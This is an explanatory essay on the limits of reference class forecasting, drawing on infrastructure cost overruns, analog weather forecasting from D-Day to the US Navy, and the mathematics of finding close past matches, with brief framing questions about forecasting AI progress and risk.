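# Limits of reference class forecasting for unprecedented AI developments

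## What is a reference class forecast?

A reference class forecast is a prediction about a new case based on how a set of similar past cases, the reference class, turned out. The forecaster expects the new outcome to fall somewhere in the range of the past ones. A builder who quotes six months for a house because the last ten took about six months is doing this informally. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the method in the 1970s to correct errors they had found in expert judgement, and the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg later developed it into a routine procedure for budgeting roads and railways. People also use it to forecast artificial intelligence (AI) when they reason from the history of electricity or nuclear power. Others argue that AI has no precedent close enough to learn from.

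*Beware the 'inside view'* recounts the best-known illustration, which comes from Kahneman's own work. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of weekly meetings, he had everyone write down how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He ranked the present team slightly below average, though his own estimate minutes earlier had been within the team's optimistic range. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later, by which time the ministry had lost interest.

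Kahneman rightly calls the accuracy of Fox's forecast a fluke that should not count as evidence for the method. The reference class existed only in Fox's memory, and its numbers differ between published versions of the story. An earlier version, reproduced in the LessWrong forum post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, gives an even chance of failure instead of 40%. Still, even this rough class was enough to show that two years was far too short.

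### The basic terms

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes an experiment in which psychology students gave what they thought were realistic completion dates for their theses. They took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted, and 70% of them finished late.

That 70% is a **base rate**, the frequency of an outcome in a reference class. The student takes the **outside view** if she sets her own plans aside and adds 22 days to the date she had in mind, because that is what happened to the others. Fox took the outside view when he answered Kahneman's question. The **inside view** starts from the details of the case. She has two chapters left, at a week each, and needs another week for the references, so she expects to finish in three weeks.

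She could also build a **structural model**, which makes a forecast from stated causal relations between quantities, usually written as equations. In her model, the days remaining equal the pages remaining divided by the pages she writes per day, which depend on her free hours and how quickly her supervisor returns drafts. She could use it to estimate how giving up her evening job would change the days remaining, which she can't do with the 22 days alone. A **simulation** runs a model forward in time, or has people or programs play roles, to see what follows. She could have a computer simulate her next two months a thousand times, with random illnesses and supervisor delays, or ask a friend to play the supervisor and raise objections to chapter three.

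These approaches overlap, because the supervisor's usual delay, which goes into the structural model, is itself a base rate. But a reference class forecast is based on the overall outcomes of past cases, while a structural model uses the relations between the parts, as seen in the past, to work out the outcome.

### Kahneman and Tversky's proposal

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a technical report published as a book chapter in 1979, recommends that forecasters keep the inside view but discount it by the right amount. Its example is a publisher predicting the sales of a book.

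The publisher begins by choosing a class, such as books on the same topic, and then estimates the average and the spread of its sales. Suppose the average is 4,000 copies. An expert who knows the manuscript next makes an intuitive estimate, say 12,000. The fourth step is to judge how well such estimates predict sales at all, which Kahneman and Tversky measure by the correlation ρ between predictions and outcomes (0 for useless, 1 for perfect). Where nobody has kept records, they suggest asking how often the expert would correctly pick the better seller of two manuscripts. If the share of correct picks is p, then 2p − 1 is a crude stand-in for ρ, so an expert who is right 80% of the time gets 0.6. The last step pulls the intuitive estimate toward the class average:

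forecast = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

= 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies

When ρ is 0, the forecast is the class average, and when ρ is 1, it is the expert's number. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for a single book is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for its class. A moderately informative reading of the manuscript, with ρ = 0.4, therefore narrows the range by only about 8%.

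This works if someone has a reasonable estimate of ρ, but ρ is also a guess for kinds of questions that nobody has forecast and scored before.

Kahneman and Tversky saw two further limits. First, some problems are "essentially unique" because hardly any data on similar outcomes exist, so the expert has only the details of the case to go on. Their examples were the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of a cure for leukemia. Second, the costs of developing two different technologies may be impossible to compare. Forecasting a different quantity sometimes helps, since the percentages by which such projects exceed their budgets may be quite comparable.

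The other limit is that the method will almost never predict an outcome outside the range of past cases. Kahneman and Tversky concede this, but argue that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly flagging many ordinary ones, which in most situations does more harm than good. That seems right for book sales. It is less persuasive when missing one exception would be worse than any number of false alarms, and people who worry about an AI catastrophe believe they face that kind of case.

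### Flyvbjerg's procedure

Kahneman and Tversky had not tested their proposal systematically, and most of the evidence for it comes from construction. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, 2005) compared budgets with final costs for 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Nine in ten went over budget, and the estimates had not improved in 70 years.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, cut the method to three steps. The planner chooses a class of completed projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, then establishes the distribution of their cost overruns, and then places the new project in that distribution. In practice the last step means adding a percentage, the uplift, to the planner's own estimate. Its size depends on how much risk the funder will bear. Among 172 past road projects, 80% had overrun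 by 32% or less. A funder who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget therefore adds 32%, and a £100 million road gets a budget of £132 million. The UK Department for Transport adopted the procedure in 2004 with these figures, all in constant prices:

| Type of project | Average past overrun | Uplift for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Uplift for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 44.7% | 40% | 57% |
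| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 23% | 55% |
| Roads | 20.4% | 15% | 32% |

The engineering firm Ove Arup made the first recorded use of the method that October, when it reviewed the plans for a second tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had added 25% to a base cost of £255 million for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Arup applied the rail uplifts instead. It estimated that the project had a 50% chance of staying within a budget of £357 million (255 × 1.40) and an 80% chance of staying within £400 million (255 × 1.57).

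The tram line Edinburgh later built allows a comparison between reference class forecasting and simulation. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Risk and optimism bias* explains that the project company listed each risk, had its staff judge how likely and how costly it was, and fed the answers into a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws the events at random many times and totals the cost each time. This produced an allowance of 15%, which the company was 90% confident would be enough. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, point out that past rail projects implied about 70% at the same level of confidence. The actual overrun was 52% in real terms. That is fairly ordinary for a rail project, between the 50% and 80% marks in the table, although the simulation had made it look very unlikely. The 52% also understates the overrun, because the line that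 opened in 2014, almost three years late, was shorter than the one in the budget. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry (2023) put the full cost of this shorter line at £835.7 million, against £545 million available for the whole route.

One tram project is not enough to show which method is better, and Flyvbjerg was comparing his own method with a rival. The simulation's allowance was too small mainly because its inputs came from people working to get the tram built. A simulation that drew its risks from past overruns would have given a larger allowance.

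Wider comparisons mostly favour the method. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average overrun on major UK projects fell from 38% to 5% after the government made reference class forecasting mandatory. The comparison is a little loose because the government no longer held the old project records, so the 38% comes from a Treasury review. A bigger budget also shrinks the overrun even if the project costs as much as before. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles and report that the method beat conventional estimates for 420 buildings in Turkey, but gave no clear reason to switch in Iceland, where transport forecasts were already fairly accurate. In another comparison they review, the method did best early in a project and did worse than ordinary regression once the design was complete, as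 one would expect if its advantage is greatest when forecasters know little about the case itself.

### What the method assumes

The method corrects for optimism. Flyvbjerg attributes overruns partly to honest optimism and partly to planners who deliberately understate costs to win funding. Cantarelli and colleagues also present the opposing view, that complexity and plain error explain most overruns and that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic. An uplift works whatever caused the old overruns, provided the same causes affect the new project about as strongly.

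Reference class forecasting assumes that the new case comes from the same process as the old ones. Statisticians call a process stationary when its rules stay the same, so that its past is a fair sample of its future. Seventy years of steady overruns suggest that transport budgeting is close to stationary. But when Flyvbjerg and Budzier compared the 2004 rail figures with a larger and newer set, the low overruns had become lower and the high ones higher. Flyvbjerg advised the inquiry that such figures need updating about every ten years.

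The forecaster must also choose the class. Any case belongs to many classes, and these may give it different probabilities. This is called the reference class problem.

### What "unprecedented" means

A case is unprecedented when no past case matches it on the features thought to decide the outcome. This is a matter of degree, since every case is new in some respect. The company behind the Edinburgh tram had never built one, but other cities had, and they had similar problems. Flyvbjerg argues that most large projects are new to the people in charge but use familiar technology, and that the outside view helps most with such projects.

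Technologies that are new to everyone are further along the scale. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite a RAND Corporation study of 44 pioneer chemical plants, which cost more than twice their initial estimates. A year after start-up, about half produced less than 75% of their intended output. No plant had a close precedent, but together they form a usable class of first attempts. The leukemia cure is even further along the scale, because no one could say in 1977 which past discoveries it would resemble.

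Placing a case on this scale requires a view of what drives the outcome. The students in the thesis experiment had no language model to draft for them. If drafting was what held them up, their figure of 22 days is of little use to today's student, but if they were mostly waiting for supervisors, it may still be about right. She cannot judge which without knowing something about how theses get delayed, so taking the outside view requires some of the inside view.

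### Four questions about AI

Whether AI has precedents depends on which question the forecaster is asking, and four of them call for separate treatment.

One question is when an AI system will first be able to do some particular thing, such as run a company unaided. Past predictions about technology, many of them about AI, came with dates, so forecasters can check how accurate those predictions were.

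Another question is how fast progress will be after that. Past progress is a fair sample only if the research process stays the same, and AI systems may change that process as they do a growing share of AI research.

Forecasters probably have more past cases for how fast AI will spread through the economy than for any other question about AI, because the spread of earlier technologies also depended on firms buying equipment, retraining staff and reorganising their work. AI may still differ from those technologies in ways that affect how fast it spreads, for instance if it can do some of the reorganising itself.

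The last question is how likely serious harm is. Forecasters can draw on a long record of accidents and misuse across many technologies, but they have no record of human extinction and never could, because nobody would be left to record it.

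## How did meteorologists forecast from past weather, and why did they stop?

Weather forecasters used past cases long before Kahneman and Tversky gave the practice a theory. By the late nineteenth century, telegraphed observations let weather services map air pressure over much of a continent the same day. Before the First World War, a forecaster looked at that map and judged where its storms were heading, using rules of thumb and memories of similar maps. Nobody could check those memories, and they were lost when the forecaster retired. In 1920 Ernest Gold of the British Meteorological Office (the Met Office) published an index that sorted the daily maps of 1905 to 1918 into types. Forecasters could use it to look up past days that resembled the current one and see what weather had followed.

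An **analog** is a past state of the atmosphere that resembles the present one. Forecasters search a **library** of recorded cases for analogs and use the weather that followed as the forecast. This is reference class forecasting with a very narrow class. The broad class for the weather on 5 June is every early June on record, and meteorologists call a forecast based on the average of that class **climatology**. An analog forecaster uses only the few past days that looked like today, hoping that what followed them will predict better than the average does.

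### How an analog forecast works

*Automated Long Range (Analog) Forecast Model* (McConathy and Thormeyer, 1974) describes each step of a forecasting system that the US Navy ran at its computer centre in Monterey, California. The Navy needed forecasts three to fifteen days ahead to route ships and plan operations.

Its library held 28 years of daily maps of the northern hemisphere, starting in 1946. The computer first selected the maps within 30 days of today's date in each year, which gave about 1,680 candidates. It compared each candidate with today's map at about 1,500 points north of latitude 20°. It made four comparisons per candidate, one using the full pressure pattern and one using only its large-scale features, both near the ground and about 5.5 kilometres up. Each comparison produced a correlation r, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones.

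Correlations tend to run higher on some of these measures than on others, so the computer put them on a common scale:

score = (r − average r of all candidates) ÷ standard deviation of r

If the average is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.15, a map with r = 0.70 scores 2. The computer averaged the four scores for each date and ranked the dates. A perfect match would have scored about 4. The best candidate typically scored about 2.3, and the fortieth about 1.5.

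The computer then dropped any of the top 40 dates whose preceding ten days of weather had looked very different from the past ten days. It kept the ten best of the remaining dates and averaged their maps point by point. To forecast tomorrow, it averaged the maps from the day after each of the ten dates, and it moved forward another day for each later forecast. The program did not calculate why the air moved. The Navy assumed that whatever had driven the earlier weather was at work again, whether or not anyone understood it.

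### The D-Day forecasts

The best-known analog forecast is thirty years older. The Allies planned to land in Normandy on 5 June 1944, and three teams of forecasters advised General Eisenhower through his chief meteorologist, James Stagg, who led their telephone conferences. Irving Krick and Ben Holzman, on the American team, worked from analogs. Sverre Petterssen, a Norwegian theorist at the Met Office's centre in Dunstable, analysed the winds high above the Atlantic, while his colleague C. K. M. Douglas relied on long experience of British weather. The Admiralty supplied the third team.

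*The D-Day landing of June 1944* (Welker, Bieli et al., 2014) describes how Krick's team kept finding analogs that suggested acceptable weather for 5 June, while Petterssen and Douglas kept expecting the weather to get worse. The Admiralty team also opposed a landing that day. Eisenhower provisionally postponed the landing on the evening of 3 June and confirmed the postponement early the next morning, when the sky over southern England was still fine.

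The winds in the Channel on 5 June reached force 6 to 7 on the Beaufort scale, or 25 to 38 miles per hour, according to Fleming (2004), in *Sverre Petterssen, the Bergen School, and the Forecasts for D-Day*. Low cloud would also have hindered the bombardment. Krick still argued in 1984 that a landing that day could have succeeded. Keith Johannessen replied that force 4 was enough to swamp a landing craft. He can't be quite right, because the American Meteorological Society gives the winds on 6 June as force 4 to 5, and the landings went ahead that day, though the sea was rough enough to make many of the troops sick. But if force 4 to 5 was barely tolerable, force 6 to 7 would probably have been disastrous, and the American forecasters, using analogs, had failed to predict it.

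Credit for 6 June is harder to settle. In a popular book of 1954, Krick wrote that the British had seen no weather that would justify the crossing, while the American analogs had shown "possible" weather. A 1970 Department of Commerce history of the US weather service supports him, reporting that the Americans said go, one British team said no, and the other was undecided until it joined the Americans. Petterssen remembered all three teams agreeing by the end of 4 June, after the flow high over the Atlantic had buckled into large waves that would slow the next storm. *D-Day Analyses* (2014), a reconstruction by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), reports that two of the three teams began 4 June expecting conditions that would allow a landing, while the third did not. That fits Petterssen's memory of how the day ended, but it also supports Krick's claim that someone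 had needed persuading.

Persson's *Right for the Wrong Reason?* re-examines the records, which include recordings of the secret telephone calls. The Allied forecasters had expected a ridge of high pressure to bring fair weather between two storms, but the ridge never arrived. The departing storm lingered, and although the cloud lifted, the wind dropped only a little. Persson credits the analogs with correctly showing the flow changing from mostly west-to-east to a wavier pattern, a change that produced the lull, but still judges the forecast overoptimistic.

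The best case for Krick seems to be that the analogs caught a large-scale change but missed a particular storm. That doesn't make the forecast for 6 June impressive, because a team that expected acceptable weather on both days was bound to look good if either day was usable.

June 1944 was a difficult month for analogs. Welker and colleagues ranked it seventh among all Junes from 1871 to 2008 for the frequency of storms around the British Isles, and ninth for maximum wind. Unusual weather has few matches in any record of past weather, and it is often the weather people most need forecast.

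The rival methods were poor at longer ranges too. Hogben, who served on the Admiralty team, recalled that the five-day forecasts were terrible even in the pleasant weather of May, although Stagg gave Eisenhower 18 substantially correct two-day forecasts. On 17 June, shortly before the next suitable tides, all three teams forecast calm weather, but a long and destructive storm followed.

ECMWF later ran a modern computer model on the surviving observations from 1944. A forecast started 60 hours ahead predicted the storm of 5 June, but one started 84 hours ahead made it much too weak. The model had a slight advantage because its starting maps used observations made up to nine hours after the forecast's start time, but it lacked many of the upper-air measurements that forecasters had in 1944. A good enough method could probably have predicted the storm two and a half days ahead from the observations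 available at the time.

### Lorenz's search for close matches

Krick may have picked bad analogs. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology best known for his work on chaos, found out how good the best ones were in *Atmospheric Predictability as Revealed by Naturally Occurring Analogues* (1969), while trying to measure how quickly small errors grow in the atmosphere. Other researchers had estimated this with computer models. *An Analytic Study of the Predictability* explains the worry that these estimates may reveal more about the model than about the real atmosphere. Lorenz used real weather instead. If two days in different years had nearly the same weather map, he could treat one as the other plus a small error and measure how quickly the two diverged.

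Lorenz obtained five years of twice-daily heights for three pressure surfaces at 1,003 grid points over the northern hemisphere. A pressure surface is the set of heights at which the air pressure has a given value, here 200, 500 or 850 millibars, and its bumps and hollows correspond to the highs and lows on a weather map. He compared maps from different years whose calendar dates were within a month of each other. He measured the gap between two maps as the square root of a weighted average of the squared height differences over all the points.

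Lorenz found many mediocre analogs but no good ones. The differences between the closest pairs took about eight days to double. But these pairs were already far apart, and large errors grow more slowly than small ones, so Lorenz extrapolated from them and inferred that small errors would double in about two and a half days. At that rate an error grows sixteenfold in ten days, so even an excellent match would soon have diverged.

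Five years of weather records is short, but even with the Navy's 28 years, McConathy and Thormeyer called a near-perfect match "unattainable". The meteorologist Huug van den Dool later estimated that finding one over the whole hemisphere would mean waiting something like 10³⁰ years.

### What the Navy got from mediocre matches

The Navy began its automated forecasts in March 1969, a few months before Lorenz published, and was still improving them in 1974. It had found a way to make some use of past weather that matched current conditions poorly.

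The first version used only the best analog. Its correlation with today's large-scale pattern averaged 0.70 to 0.75, so the old map accounted for only about half of the variation in the new one. The forecasts only occasionally beat climatology or **persistence**, which is the forecast that today's weather will continue. In July 1970 the Navy switched to the average of ten analogs. Because the ten maps differed from today's in partly different ways, some of their errors cancelled out. The average's correlation with today's map was usually 0.10 to 0.20 higher than that of the best of the ten.

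The Navy then scored every forecast against what happened, a routine that meteorologists call **verification**. The new version beat persistence from about the third day onwards. Climatology was harder to beat:

| Days ahead | Share of forecasts that beat climatology, July 1970 to November 1972 | Share that beat it, December 1972 to May 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 81% | 97% |
| 6 to 10 | 29% | 51% |
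| 11 to 15 | 19% | 29% |

The forecasts improved after the Navy started matching past weather maps against a more complete version of the current map. On average, the later forecasts were better than climatology for about eight days.

The averaging smoothed away individual storms, and the forecast changes were only about half as large as the real ones. Choosing analogs by how well they matched in the local region seemed to improve local forecasts a little. In a trial of 34 two-week forecasts of rain or no rain at Monterey, regional analogs were right on 67.7% of days in the first week, compared with 61.7% for hemispheric analogs and 60.9% for climatology (the long-term average). In the second week, regional analogs were right on only 56.2% of days and hemispheric ones on 54.2%, so a forecaster would have done better using climatology. The Navy stopped issuing its 15-day local forecasts in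 early 1974 because too few people wanted them.

Choosing the analogs was also difficult. Over 50 forecasts, the ten analogs the computer picked scored 0.465 on average, on a scale where a perfect forecast would score between 3 and 4. With hindsight, the best ten of the same 40 candidates would have scored 0.974. So the past days that looked most like the current one were often not the ones followed by the most similar weather. Requiring similar weather beforehand didn't help either, and the strictest version of that requirement gave the worst forecasts. Flyvbjerg's planners face the same difficulty when they choose past railways to compare with a new one, and they have far fewer chances to check their choices.

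Sometimes past weather matched current weather very closely. For 41 days, from 25 December 1969 to 3 February 1970, the weather of the whole hemisphere followed that of early 1960 almost day by day. Anyone who judged the method on that winter alone would have thought it remarkably accurate.

### The British monthly forecasts

The Met Office tried to forecast the weather a month ahead in response to demand created by the severe winter of 1962–63. The air minister, Hugh Fraser, at first refused to publish long-range forecasts because exceptionally severe weather "cannot be reliably forecast more than a day or two in advance" (Hansard, 1963). In February a member of Parliament objected that American 30-day forecasts for Britain had been remarkably accurate that winter. Fraser replied that only 32 of 108 American outlooks were correct when checked against London's weather, and that the recent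 run might be a fluke (Hansard, 1963). If each outlook had named one of three equally likely categories, guessing would have got about 36 right.

The Met Office nevertheless issued its first public monthly forecast that December. Its forecasters looked for past years with similar weather in the weeks before the forecast period, and based their predictions on what followed. The Spectator's *Long-Range Guessing* (1963) complained that only the last five of the forecast's eighty words, "but little snow is expected", could be wrong. The Met Office replied in a letter, printed in The Spectator as *Fair Weather Forecast*, that it chose its phrases so that their accuracy could be checked afterwards.

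The forecasts did poorly in such checks. Oerlemans, Nap and van den Dool (1981), in *A verification of monthly weather forecasts in the seventies*, scored seven schemes from 1970 to 1979, including one for southeast England. They found negligible skill, except that a few schemes predicted the month's average temperature 10% better than climatology.

Murphy (2022), in *Ensembles and probabilities in the 1980s*, reports that the Met Office stopped issuing the forecasts to the public in 1980 but kept supplying them to paying customers. By then it relied mainly on a statistical method that used recent pressure patterns and sea temperatures to calculate the probabilities of six typical patterns for the coming weeks. Analogs still had a small role, as forecasters used them, along with regression, to estimate temperature and rainfall from a pressure pattern. The forecasts first drew on a physical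 model of the atmosphere in September 1985, when the average of seven runs showed some skill for about 20 days.

For monthly forecasts, a statistical method, rather than physics, first replaced analogs. This method also depended entirely on past weather, but it used the relations between quantities across the whole record, whereas an analog forecast uses what happened after a few similar cases. The statistical forecasts had only modest skill, though Murphy reports that they did better in the 1980s than the monthly forecasts of the 1970s.

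### Scarce matches or a better rival?

Weather services in Sweden and the United States began making routine forecasts in the mid-1950s by **numerical weather prediction**, in which a computer solves the physical equations of the atmosphere from its measured present state. The Met Office made its first operational computer forecast on 2 November 1965, according to its *Numerical Weather Prediction at 60*. Lorenz did not publish until 1969, so the usual summary, that meteorologists abandoned analogs for lack of close matches, doesn't fit the dates for forecasts a day or two ahead.

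Martin-Nielsen (2017), in *Scientific forecasting?*, shows that many of the Met Office's senior staff were reluctant to adopt computer forecasting. In 1960 its director of research, Reginald Sutcliffe, wrote that he was rather pleased to report that the computer was "not yet a great success story". By early 1965, however, trials had convinced the Met Office's research committee that computed charts were better than hand-drawn ones. John Mason, who took over as director that October, thought that the traditional techniques could not be improved much further. Besides better accuracy, he wanted meteorology to have the prestige of physics, and he overruled senior staff who asked for another six to twelve months of testing.

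Computer forecasts were compared with forecasts that drew on all of a forecaster's skills, and remembering past weather maps was only one of them. So none of this shows how well analogs in particular worked.

Yiou and Déandréis write in *Stochastic Ensemble Climate Forecast with an Analogue Model* that meteorologists dropped analogs when numerical prediction arrived because they judged the performance of analogs inadequate. Whether analogs perform adequately depends on which method they are compared with. Yiou and Déandréis tested their own analog system on the years 1970 to 2010, and it beat both climatology and persistence for European temperatures averaged over periods of 5 to 80 days, but it could not outperform numerical prediction.

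The Navy's choices are the best evidence on the question because it used both methods at the same time. Close matches were equally scarce whether it was forecasting the second day or the eighth. Yet it used physical models for the first few days and analogs after that, because the models of the time had no skill further ahead. McConathy and Thormeyer wrote that their analog system was "not designed to be permanent". They expected physical models to overtake it once satellites and automatic weather stations provided better starting data and faster computers could run the models. Better physical models therefore explain when forecasters gave up analogs, and why they did so at some ranges before others.

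Forecasting with equations could become so much better than matching because close matches were scarce. A forecaster with a near-perfect match would have had little need for equations, at least when forecasting several days ahead. The Navy's matches had correlations of about 0.7, and years of experiments with the selection rules barely improved the accuracy of its forecasts. Better instruments could not do much for the library of past maps either. Satellites improved maps of current weather, but they could not supply observations of the oceans in 1950, and their data cast doubt on many of the old ocean maps.

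The usual summary is about half right. It also leaves out that mediocre analogs were worth using as long as nothing better had been shown to work. For the Navy, they were worth using from roughly the third to the eighth day of a forecast. Beyond that, the long-term average was usually safer.

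## Why are close matches so rare?

In his 1873 *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will*, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell accepted that the same causes always have the same effects, but thought this of little use in a world where "the same antecedents never again concur, and nothing ever happens twice". Anyone who forecasts from experience relies on a looser principle, "that from like antecedents follow like consequents". Maxwell thought this principle worked for the planets, because a small change in their starting positions changes their later positions only slightly, but failed for a rock balanced on a mountainside.

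A forecaster therefore has to find a past case that is similar enough, and then hope that the similarity lasts. Lorenz and the US Navy struggled to find such cases, for a mathematical reason that applies to many records besides weather maps.

### How large the library has to be

*The prediction of future from the past* (Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues, 2012) describes the state of a system at any moment as a list of numbers, such as the air pressure at many places. Two states match if the distance between them is no more than ε, a tolerance the forecaster chooses. Yesterday's weather does not count as a match for today's, since the two are alike only because it has had little time to change.

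Suppose that 50 days in a 1,000-day record match today. Matching days then come round every 20 days on average, and the share of days that match is 1/20. The average wait is one divided by the share. In a long enough record the share settles at the probability of a match, so

average wait for a match = 1 ÷ probability of a match

This is Kac's lemma, which the mathematician Mark Kac proved in 1947.

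The probability depends on how many things have to match. Say the temperature in one town varies over a range L of 20 degrees, and the forecaster wants it to fall within a band ε of 1 degree. About one day in 20 will do. If the pressure somewhere far away must match equally well, and it varies independently of the temperature, only one in 20 of those days will do, or one in 400 overall. Each further independent quantity divides the share by 20 again. For D such quantities the probability is roughly (ε/L)^D, and the number of recorded states M that the library needs is roughly

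M ~ (L/ε)^D

D is the number of **effective degrees of freedom**, the independent quantities that must match for two states to count as alike at the scale of interest. It is usually far smaller than the number of measurements, because neighbouring measurements rise and fall together. In *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances*, Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2021) found that wind patterns measured at 8,190 points over the sea around Brittany had only about 13 effective degrees of freedom on average, and mostly between 7 and 19.

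At 5% precision, L/ε is 20, and the formula gives these libraries:

| Effective degrees of freedom | Daily maps needed | Length of record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 days |
| 2 | 400 | 13 months |
| 3 | 8,000 | 22 years |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 8,800 years |
| 7 | 1.3 billion | 3.5 million years |
| 10 | 10¹³ | 28 billion years |

The last figure is about twice the age of the universe. Gammaitoni and Vulpiani (2024), in *Prediction and Inference*, use the same 5% and conclude that finding a match is practically impossible even with six or seven degrees of freedom.

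The formula also implies that the best match in a library of M maps is likely to be off by about L × M^(−1/D). With three degrees of freedom, a century of daily maps should contain a match within 3% of the range. With ten, the best match would be off by 35%, and a thousand years of maps would reduce that only to 28%, so waiting for the library to grow would help little.

### How far to trust the formula

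These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best. Cecconi and colleagues tested the formula on one of Lorenz's simple computer models, in which a ring of variables represents a weather quantity around a circle of latitude. They ran it with 20 variables and with 21, stored up to ten million states, and searched for matches to 1,000 of them. The larger ring had fewer effective degrees of freedom, about 3.1 compared with 6.6 for the smaller one. This difference came from the particular settings they chose, but it shows that counting variables is a poor way to estimate D.

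At 1% precision, 100 stored states were enough for the ring with 3.1 degrees of freedom, although the bare formula gives 1.6 million. Ten million states were too few for the ring with 6.6 degrees of freedom. *Forecasting in Light of Big Data* (Hosni and Vulpiani, 2017) puts the requirement for that ring at a billion or more, while the formula gives about 10¹³. The formula can therefore overestimate the number of states needed by a factor of around ten thousand.

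The error is so large because the formula leaves out a constant that depends on the system and on how the forecaster measures distance. Platzer and colleagues estimated this constant for the Brittany winds and found that matches were typically 0.4 to 0.7 times as far away as the formula implies. This correction is raised to the 13th power, so it shrinks the required library by a factor of roughly 100 to 150,000.

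If the figures in the table above were too high by a factor of ten thousand, five degrees of freedom would need less than a year of maps instead of 8,800 years, but ten would still need nearly three million years. The formula can therefore rule out numbers much larger than five, but it can't be used to decide whether five is too many.

Other corrections increase the size of the library needed to find a match. Kac's lemma gives an average wait, and a library of that length has only about a 63% chance of containing a match, even if its entries are independent. Van den Dool required a 95% chance, which takes a library three times as long. Nicolis later found that waits vary widely around their average and that some states, particularly unusual ones, need a much larger library than others. Entries that resemble each other also add little. Platzer and colleagues had about 40,000 hourly wind maps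 but estimated that these were equivalent to only 1,500 to 3,000 independent ones.

A forecaster who wants a base rate also needs many matches, because a single past case can't show how often an outcome occurs. Suppose a library of 10,000 states is just large enough to provide one close match on ten degrees of freedom. Platzer and colleagues calculate that to get 25 matches of the same quality from that library, the forecaster must cut the description to about six degrees of freedom.

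When D is large, even the best match is poor, but the next few are almost as close. By the same paper's formula, the tenth-best match is only about a quarter farther away than the best with 13 degrees of freedom, but more than twice as far with three. This helps explain why the Navy could average ten analogs without losing much similarity.

Even with these corrections, a close match over a whole hemisphere is too rare to search for. In 1994, Van den Dool estimated a wait of 10³⁰ years for two flow patterns that agree to within observational error. At 5% precision, the bare formula gives a wait of that length for about 25 degrees of freedom. Gammaitoni and Vulpiani think that the atmosphere most likely has between 1,000 and 10,000, and the wait in years would then have more than a thousand digits. The count depends on how much fine detail has to match, and *Dynamical proxies of North Atlantic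 predictability and extremes* (Faranda, Messori and Yiou, 2017) notes that reliable estimates have been hard to get. All of these counts give a wait far longer than the century of maps a forecaster has to search.

### Is chaos to blame?

The usual explanation for unpredictable weather is chaos, the tendency of small differences to grow exponentially. If two states start a small distance apart, then after a time T

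distance = initial distance × e^(λT)

where λ measures how fast the system pulls nearby states apart. A forecaster who can tolerate an error of Δ can therefore use a match for a time of about

(1/λ) × ln(Δ ÷ initial distance)

If errors double at the rate Lorenz inferred for small errors, a match that starts with an eighth of the tolerable error stays useful for three doublings, or about a week. But the forecaster must first find a match, and the size of the library needed for that does not depend on the error growth rate, λ.

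Cecconi and colleagues show this with a chain of oscillators that behaves with complete regularity. Ten clocks illustrate the same thing. Each has one hand that turns at a steady speed, and no speed is a simple multiple of another. Someone checks once a day whether every hand is back in the same twentieth of its dial as today. The average wait is 20¹⁰ days, the same 28 billion years as in the table, even though the clocks are not chaotic. Yet anyone who has measured the speeds accurately can calculate where the hands will be next month without looking at any past positions.

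The ring of 21 variables is the opposite case. It is chaotic, but its matches are plentiful because it has only about three effective degrees of freedom. The number of degrees of freedom therefore determines whether a good match is likely to exist, and chaos limits how long that match stays useful. Chaos also limits physical models of the weather, but unlike matching, they can start from a state that has never occurred before.

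### Where matching works

Tides are the standard example of successful prediction from past records. Laplace had worked out the governing equations, but the shape of real coasts made them too hard to solve for a particular harbour. Lord Kelvin and George Darwin showed that adding up 10 or 20 regular oscillations, fitted to a harbour's past records, predicted its water level well. They built a machine of gears and pulleys to do the sum, and such machines were used until about the 1960s. The sea's full motion, including ripples and turbulence, has a huge number of degrees of freedom, but ships need only the water level, and Cecconi and colleagues cite studies that found only three or four degrees of freedom in its record.

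Tidal prediction is a slightly imperfect example of forecasting from the past alone. Because the Moon and the Sun drive the tides, Kelvin and Darwin took the periods of the oscillations from astronomy and needed the records only to find the size of each oscillation at a given harbour. The past was informative because so few quantities mattered, but theory had identified those quantities.

Forecasting for a small area and a short time also reduces D. In 1989 van den Dool tried this for a point over West Virginia. He looked for past winter days that resembled the current one within about 900 kilometres of that point, and forecast 12 hours ahead. Weather from farther away mostly has too little time to reach the point, so it does not need to match.

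Van den Dool compared maps of the height of the 500-millibar pressure surface. To beat persistence, an analog had to be within about 40 metres of the current map, and a 15-year library almost always contained one. The average gap over 3,000 forecasts was 33 metres, and a few percent of the matches were as close as the instruments could measure. He then searched again from the 12-hour forecast map, and the resulting 24-hour forecast beat persistence by a larger margin. Persistence is a weak baseline, but these results show that 15 years of maps can be enough when the forecasting problem is small. A single search for a longer forecast would need a wider circle, which would raise D.

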